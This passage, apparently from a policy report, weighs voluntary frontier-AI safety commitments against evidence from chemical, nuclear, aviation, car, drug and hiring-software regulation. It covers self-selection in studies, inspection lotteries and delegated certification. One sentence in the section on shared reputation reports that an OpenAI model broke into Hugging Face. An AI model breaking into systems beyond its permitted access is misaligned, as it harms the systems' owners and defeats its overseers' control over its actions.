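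The voluntary commitments also produced some outside testing and some real safeguards. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against weapons research, and that other companies then introduced similar ones. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the policy made the filters a condition of releasing more capable models. In autumn 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and it had begun working with them by the end of November, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

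Much of this would be worth having even if companies did it only because it was easy. But governments worry most about what companies will do when safety measures hurt their business. To show that a voluntary commitment can hold then, a company would have to accept a large loss because of an earlier promise. The table lists the closest cases.

| Case | Had the company promised it? | What it cost |
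|---|---|---|
| Anthropic introduces ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Yes, in its policy | "Reasonable costs", according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of a model, September 2026 | Possibly: its framework forbids releasing a high-risk model without adequate safeguards | Not reported |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, autumn 2026 | Yes, earlier that autumn | Not reported, probably modest |
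| Anthropic delays its next model, November 2026 | No: it had dropped its promise to pause | At least six weeks |

The last case looks the most expensive. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Six weeks is a long delay in this industry, yet the company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

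The delay shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without a law. It is weaker evidence that developers keep their commitments, because the policy no longer required a pause. Anthropic had said in April only that it remained free to pause if it saw fit.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and often criticises the company, agrees that it sometimes acts well "at substantial cost". These sacrifices may well be real, but they reflect what one company's leaders wanted at the time. A government that counts on such sacrifices is relying on those leaders, and on their staying in charge, more than on any document they signed.

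None of these cases clearly shows a company making a large sacrifice to keep an earlier promise. Some such sacrifices may have gone unnoticed, since a company that holds a model back for a month to finish a safeguard doesn't have to announce it. Most frameworks may also never have required one. If a framework does, the company can argue, as Anthropic did in February, that stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead.

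## Voluntary programmes in other industries

Other industries have a much longer record of voluntary programmes than AI. Chemical companies have run them since the 1980s, and American law makes large factories report their toxic releases whether or not they belong to one. Economists can therefore compare members with non-members, and most have found that membership made little difference. Programmes in nuclear power, aviation and car braking have better records, and in each case an outsider could check the companies' work or punish failures.

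### Who joins a programme

Comparing companies that join a voluntary programme with those that don't can give a wrong estimate of its effect, because the two groups may already differ. Suppose members cut their pollution by 30% while other companies cut theirs by 10%. If the members had already ordered cleaner equipment and joined to get credit for it, the programme caused none of the 20-percentage-point difference. The comparison can also make a useful programme look useless, if the dirtiest companies join because they most need help and they find it hardest to improve.

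Economists call this problem self-selection. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that self-selection and poor data have led people to overstate how well such programmes work. Every study below has to deal with self-selection.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and required its members, about 180 companies in the 1990s, to take part. The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but in principle they could comply by using less office paper.

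Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant's emissions with the usual level for its size and line of business. Large, well-known and relatively dirty companies were the most likely to join Responsible Care. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but members cut theirs more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, non-members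 cut emissions faster than before, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and neighbours to the companies outside it.

To deal with self-selection, the study also compared members with themselves before and after joining, which removes any lasting difference between members and other companies. The members' disadvantage was then no longer statistically significant. But the resulting estimate depends only on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of those, since membership grew only from 130 to 160. The output data were also poor. Plants had to report this year's production as a ratio of last year's, and a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might write 0.8, 8 or 80. The study therefore shows no sign of a benefit but can't rule out a small one.

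Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for instrumental variables, which here means reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs the company less because it already has to do some of the work. Dow's plant in Louisiana then also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to conditions in Louisiana.

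They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of average cuts. King and Lenox had suggested that this could happen because a company can point to its membership when neighbours or regulators complain, and may then make less effort to cut pollution.

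The Dow example assumes that the company learns nothing in New Jersey that helps it in Louisiana. If it does, the Louisiana plant will be cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and the programme will look more effective than it was. Another instrument, whether a company belonged to the association before 1989, is easier to doubt, since old members may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution. The size of the harm is also uncertain. The draft, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Both studies cover the programme before it required outside certification, so they can't show whether certification fixed the programme.

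### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives asking them to help cut national releases of 17 dangerous chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They did not have to set their own targets and could drop out without penalty. The EPA rewarded them with certificates and publicity. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal a year early, but the agency measured progress from 1988, so any reductions in the three years before the programme began also counted.

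The first major evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), was favourable. It studied chemical companies and found, after correcting for self-selection, that joining the programme reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they did something costly, but it raised their expected long-run profitability.

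Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed with the first study. (Madhu Khanna wrote the first study, and Neha Khanna the second.) They tracked companies from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited in 1991 until 1995, and concluded that emissions were falling for reasons unrelated to the programme. The two studies cover different industries and years, so the programme might have briefly helped chemical companies cut emissions, but it would be unwise to rely on the earlier result alone.

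In a follow-up, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared plants whose parent companies had all joined the programme. Some of these plants had also made their own commitment to the EPA, and the study found that this made no difference to emissions. This design avoids comparing companies that join with companies that don't, but it would miss a benefit that reached all of a company's plants through head office. Vidovic and Khanna also cite a study by Bi and Khanna that included plants of companies outside the programme and linked participation with a significant fall in emissions.

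| Study | Who was compared | How it handled self-selection | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 chemical plants, 1987–96 | Compared members with themselves before and after joining | Slower improvement, but not significantly so after the correction |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 chemical plants, 1988–2001 | Used reasons for joining unrelated to the plant's own pollution | Pollution 15.9% higher |
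| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies, 1991–93 | Corrected statistically for who joined | Significantly lower releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2007 | Invited companies in 19 industry groups, 1991–95 | Separated the programme's effect from an independent trend | No effect |
| Vidovic and Khanna, 2011 | 2,034 plants of companies that had joined, 1991–95 | Compared only plants whose parent had joined | No effect |

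Broader reviews are only slightly more encouraging. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies and found disappointing results, which Darnall attributed partly to weak goals, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). A comparison of several programmes in Resources (2007) put their effects at between zero and 28%, and concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend where people want major changes in behaviour. *Motivating without Mandates*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that even studies which detect an effect generally find a small one, and that the most effective programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the research on why organisations join such programmes and on their environmental effects.

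None of these comparisons can detect a benefit that members and non-members share equally. If a programme's workshops teach the whole industry a better process, or fear of a new law makes every company more careful, members will look no better than the rest.

### The nuclear operators' institute

Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The companies founded INPO in 1979, within months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, inspect and grade each site every year or two. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the regulation scholar Joseph Rees, describes how the institute's president presented the grades to a closed meeting of chief executives, where everyone could see whose plants were worst.

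The executives cared about one another's grades because another serious accident might have closed all their reactors. They also had money at stake, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the operator's own insurance covers. The limit on that contribution is now well over $100 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the institute's grades when it sets premiums.

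The threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed up the institute's programme. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time and competed little, so a company lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely.

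Rees judged the institute highly successful, and emergency shutdowns did fall sharply in the 1980s. But the NRC tightened its own requirements in the same years, and nobody can say how much of the improvement each body caused. Both the institute's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors also failed for years to notice that acid was eating through the thick steel of the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers discovered the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining remained. They found it during an inspection that the NRC had demanded after other plants reported cracks.

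### Aviation incident reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, has run the system since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before it passes on the lessons.

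The FAA offers limited protection in return. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within 10 days, the agency will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. People now file roughly 100,000 reports a year. The total can't show how safe flying is, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported, but several reports about the same confusing runway are enough to justify a warning.

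Pilots value this protection because the FAA would otherwise punish them. An AI company has few federal penalties to escape, so a promise of leniency gives it less reason to report an incident to the Super Intelligence Force. The aviation system also deals with individuals, and an engineer at an AI laboratory probably fears their employer more than the government. A similar system for AI would therefore also have to protect engineers from dismissal.

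### Automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with over 99% of the American market promised to fit it to nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022 and to heavier pickups and vans three years later. They made the promise to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. NHTSA expected the agreement to make the technology standard three years sooner than a formal rule could (NHTSA, *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers*, 2016).

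The carmakers kept their promise to fit automatic emergency braking. Each reported its progress annually. By August 2019, four had equipped virtually all their lighter vehicles (IIHS, *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target*, 2019). About 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022 had the system. On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced that Stellantis, the last company with heavier vehicles to equip, had finished (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

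The promise was easy to keep, however. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car could therefore qualify and still hit the obstacle at 15 mph. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told the Associated Press (2016) that the standards were too low to save many lives, if any. PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) reported that safety advocates had petitioned for a binding rule instead.

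Congress ordered such a rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* explains that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, faster than the carmakers' tests. The carmakers' promise also did not require systems to detect pedestrians. The agency doubted that the market would provide pedestrian detection quickly, because the people it protects are not the ones choosing the car. Under the new rule, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The agency expects this to save at least 362 lives a year.

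The rule has not yet changed any cars. Its deadline is September 2029, and an industry association challenged it in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month and had not resumed it by April 2026 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The public can still comment on the proposal, although the headline of the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final. The agency says that 2025 models still struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement carried in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

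The agreement delivered a modest improvement on time, while a much more ambitious rule may take effect 15 years after the carmakers made their promise. The agreement may have contributed to that delay by making a rule seem less urgent in 2016. The carmakers might also have fitted the brakes without it, because the technology already worked and helped to sell cars, and the government planned to include it in its safety ratings from 2018. Since nearly the whole market signed up, researchers have no group of non-signatories to compare. Many current systems exceed the 2016 standard. The insurers' institute attributes this partly to its own tougher tests, which suggests that published ratings can push companies to keep improving after they have met a fixed promise.

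### Conditions for success

Andrew King, who worked on the Responsible Care study, says successful programmes tend to have an outside force that can discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). The cases above suggest that programmes also work better when there are few firms, the firms share a reputation and the results can be measured.

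| Condition | Responsible Care, before certification | 33/50 | INPO | Braking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | About 180 | About 1,300 | A few dozen at first | 20 |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weak, across many industries | Strong | Weak, since buyers compare brands |
| Measurable results | Public data on emissions, but no targets in the codes | Public data, but only a national target | Yes | Yes |
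| Outside verification | None required | None beyond the emissions reports required by law | Peer inspectors and the NRC | Annual public reports and the insurers' institute |
| Credible regulatory threat | General, whatever a member did | None for leaving or falling short | The NRC could close a plant | Advocates were asking for a rule |

These are only a few cases, and people remember INPO and the braking agreement partly because they went well. Not all of the conditions are necessary. The carmakers had little shared reputation to protect, but their promise cost little to keep, and anyone could check it by counting the cars that complied.

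Few companies develop frontier AI, and the White House accord includes only six. But they compete much harder than the nuclear utilities did, and a laboratory that helps a rival with safety may also reveal how its own models work. Developers abroad that publish their models' weights are outside the group.

AI companies partly share a reputation. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress proposed rules for every frontier developer. But AI companies also win customers by seeming safer than their rivals, so a company can benefit when a rival fails. The Price-Anderson Act makes nuclear plant operators help pay for one another's accidents, and AI has no equivalent. Congress could create one, but careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, and a pool of six companies could not cover a catastrophe.

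Frontier AI is furthest from meeting the condition of measurable results. Unplanned reactor shutdowns used to be frequent enough for the institute to see whether a plant was improving. AI companies can count security breaches and measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody knows how well these figures predict a catastrophe. The accord sets no common measure even for what companies can count.

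The accord's planned outside audits would put its signatories ahead of where the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was in its first decade. But the auditors will answer to company boards, whereas the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can take a bad inspection report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The regulatory threat comes more from states such as California and New York than from Washington, given the president's promise not to support restrictions.

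## Enforceable rules in other industries

The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because companies decide for themselves whether to join. Workplace safety offers unusually clean evidence that enforcement works, because inspections are compulsory and for a decade California chose some of the sites by lottery. There was no such lottery for cars, medicines or nuclear power, but these industries have long records of what rules cost and achieve.

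### A lottery for inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not chosen, pairing workplaces of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the improvement seemed to last for at least five years.

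Random selection matters because agencies usually send inspectors where somebody has just complained or been hurt. Those sites are more dangerous than average, so comparing them with other sites would make inspections look harmful. Following the same sites over time can make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose a factory normally has 10 injuries a year, has 16 in a bad year, and then gets an inspection. The next year it would probably have about 10 again anyway, but the inspector will seem to have prevented six. Choosing sites at random avoids both problems.

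The researchers also avoided the injury logs that companies keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order companies to fill them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if nobody else gets hurt. Workers' compensation claims don't have this problem.

The inspections had no visible effect on jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best estimate was a 2.7% rise in employment, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large job loss is very unlikely. The interval for sales ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so a substantial loss of sales remains possible.

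Testifying to Congress, Levine (2012) very roughly estimated that an inspection saves $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, assuming that all injury costs fall by 26%. If they fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the figure would be about $86,000.

A Department of Labor review rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the full list of companies in the lottery, so they had to find comparable companies themselves, and inspectors had some choice over which selected sites to visit. A larger federal study fixed the first problem by following 13,251 workplaces that had all been in a lottery between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, sites chosen for the inspection list had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years, and those that inspectors visited had 4% fewer. The result narrowly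 missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Each visit cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, or roughly $4,250 per injury, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect of the same federal programme at 9% over five years. The longer period may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that inspectors visited about a quarter of the sites not selected in the lottery within three years anyway, which makes the selected and unselected sites look more alike than they should. The true effect is probably between 3% and 9%.

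None of these studies measures how much the prospect of an inspection improves sites that are never inspected. They also leave out the cost of rules that companies follow without being inspected.

### Cars and careless drivers

The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019 (*50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). The agency is judging its own work, and its totals appear to include equipment that carmakers fitted before any rule required it. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separate that equipment from what the rules required. They count the extra fuel that heavier cars burn as a cost.

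| Equipment | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Benefit per dollar, leaving out quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted voluntarily | $464 billion | $6.4 trillion | $14 | $3.10 |
| Fitted because of a rule | $586 billion | $10.9 trillion | $19 | $3.90 |

The safety equipment that regulators required was better value than the equipment carmakers adopted on their own. Carmakers fit what buyers will pay for, and buyers may undervalue protection for passengers and other people on the road.

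In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, but belted drivers crash twice as often. Then as many drivers die as before, and pedestrians are in twice as much danger. Peltzman's statistics suggested that something like this happened after the first federal standards of 1966. He found that accidents became more common but less harmful, and that driver deaths did not fall.

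Most later researchers found much less offsetting. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) linked the standards with about 37,000 fewer deaths between 1975 and 1978. Regulated cars also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts that they would kill more. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

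*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) supported Peltzman. The study followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. But the sample contained only 32 accidents with even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

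Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because states adopted them at different times and enforced them differently. Stronger laws let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while weaker laws allow a fine only if the police have stopped the driver for something else. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used data up to 2019 and found that the stronger laws cut deaths among people in cars by 5–9%. The weaker laws had a smaller effect, which disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Enforcement probably explains part of the gap, although the main estimates showed no clear further fall in deaths when states moved from a weaker law to a stronger one. Pedestrian deaths did not rise in most versions of the analysis.

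Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, likewise found no significant offsetting, but their estimate of the lives saved by belts was well below the regulator's. Official estimates of the benefits of car-safety rules may therefore be too high. Even if the true benefits were half the official estimate, the required equipment would still return about $9 for every dollar spent.

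In an interview published as Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but he still expects every regulation to provoke some offsetting behavior. For example, an AI developer whose model has passed a required test might take more risks with whatever the test doesn't cover.

### Medicines and the cost of delay

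Early American drug law put the burden of proof on the government. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. Prosecutors produced the death certificates of people who had taken it, but the jury ruled for the salesman. In 1938, after a medicine with a poisonous ingredient killed 107 people, Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. However, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within a set period, the drug was approved automatically.

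Thalidomide tested this system. A German company sold it as a sleeping pill, and thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with deformities. Global Health NOW recounts that Frances Kelsey at the FDA distrusted the safety data and kept asking for more until the American company withdrew its application to sell the drug. Public alarm then helped Congress pass a stricter law in 1962, which ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

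The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, although the company had given it to some doctors for experimental use. Cato Institute (2024) argues that the FDA might well have approved the drug eventually, and quotes two researchers who think that even the 1962 law would not have stopped it. The delay protected Americans because it gave evidence time to arrive from Europe. An AI regulator could not count on early evidence from other countries if companies released each model everywhere on the same day.

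Delay also does harm, which Peltzman (1973) tried to measure in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a model from earlier data on the size of the drug market, and it predicted about 41 a year for the later period without the new law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5–10% on all drug purchases.

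Peltzman's model rests on only 15 years of data, and new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 law passed. He treats that fall as temporary. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, the law would account for a drop of about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. But a comparison with Britain supports him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71. The calculation leaves out any gain in safety. It also can't easily capture the value of better evidence, which the law promoted by helping to make the controlled trial the standard test of whether a drug works.

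Critics called the slowdown the "drug lag". By 1976, according to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress made drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which let the agency increase its review staff by 60% and promise faster decisions. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent study of the costs of FDA regulation, found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

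Regulators also have an incentive to move too slowly. If an official approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. If the official spends two extra years on a drug that would save 1,000 people a year, 2,000 people die, but their families will probably never know that the drug could have saved them. Officials who license AI models would face the same temptation to delay, particularly with models that could speed up medical research.

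### Nuclear power and the price of changing rules

No American reactor ordered after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975 produced power until 2023, when one started up at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Critics often say the agency stopped new construction, but utilities had other reasons to cancel orders, because growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s and interest rates rose. The NRC also licensed two new reactors at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina, whose owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. A more serious criticism is that regulation made reactors too expensive to build.

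*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that later American plants generally cost more than earlier ones, even with the same reactor design. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Regulation contributed to these costs because builders had to document more of their work and sometimes redo it when requirements changed.

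To separate the causes, the researchers studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and inspectors interrupting construction | 30% |
| Research and redesign, some of it for safety | 30% |
| Other losses of productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials | 40% |

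The 30% for interruptions leaves out part of the cost of regulation, because safety requirements also influenced some of the redesign. It also cannot safely be applied to a whole plant, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. Still, the figure makes it hard to blame the regulator for everything. Projects in Finland and France, which have their own regulators, also ran late and over budget. At Vogtle and VC Summer, crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's own guidelines assumed.

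The Cato Institute, which usually favours less regulation, agrees that it is difficult to separate the effects of rules from those of management and design. Some of the rules followed accidents, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The worst delays came when new standards forced builders to rework plants already under construction. A strict rule that companies know about from the start often costs less than a milder one introduced partway through a project. An AI regulator could limit this problem by applying new standards only to training runs that had not begun, except in an emergency.

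Nobody has a good estimate of the benefits of nuclear regulation, because the accidents it is meant to prevent are rare. A full account would also have to include the harm from whatever replaced the reactors that regulation kept from being built. That was often coal, which causes deadly air pollution.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has strict rules and an expert regulator, but two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each crash, a sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

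The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying an aircraft on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA used to appoint the engineers who did this work, and they reported to the FAA. Under the system used for the 737 MAX, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing's managers.

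Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training. Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing engineers who answered questions about their certification work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure.

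The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and many other countries grounded it before the United States did.

Delegation had worked reasonably well for decades, and company engineers knew things that FAA staff did not. But Boeing controlled the careers of the people checking its work. In late 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these engineers individually and prohibited companies from interfering with them. The internal teams in the White House accord have no such protection, and under the July version of the FRONTIER Act a developer would still choose its own verifier.

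### What makes rules work

Rules work better when somebody checks compliance. The federal workplace safety agency and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which sites to inspect. A regulator of frontier AI would not have this problem, because it could keep inspectors at every developer. But since there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, inspectors would probably do best with what people already know how to check, such as security, incident records and whether a company ran the tests it promised.

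Regulators need enough expert inspectors. Kelsey could resist an application because she understood the weaknesses in its data. A regulator with too few experts tends either to delay its decisions, as the FDA did before 1992, or to hand them to the industry, as the FAA did. Paying for more staff is often cheaper than either.

Penalties have to be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection. In the late 1980s the federal workplace safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, as Levine told Congress, presumably because companies that had not been fined started keeping better records. Losing sales can hurt a company more than a fine. Boeing's 2021 settlement of a criminal charge over the MAX included a $244 million fine, while the 20-month grounding cost the company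 around $20 billion.

Safety reviewers' independence depends more on who controls them than on who funds their work. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work but cannot choose the reviewer or dismiss one who rejects a drug. Boeing could choose the engineers who checked the 737 MAX and decide their promotions.

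## How enforceable AI rules have worked so far

Binding rules for AI have a much shorter record than rules for cars or nuclear reactors. The longest-studied American example covers software that helps employers choose staff. Hiring software is very different from frontier AI, but the case shows what happens when a law requires companies to publish audits and the responsible agency does little to check compliance.

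### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers in the city that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year, and the employer must post the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

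The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 complies and may keep using the tool.

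Few employers published audit reports or notices to job candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters read every CV alongside the software's score can decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. An outsider can't distinguish that employer from one that has no such tool or one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers with poor audit results also have a reason not to publish them, because a published ratio of 0.75 could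 help a rejected candidate sue.

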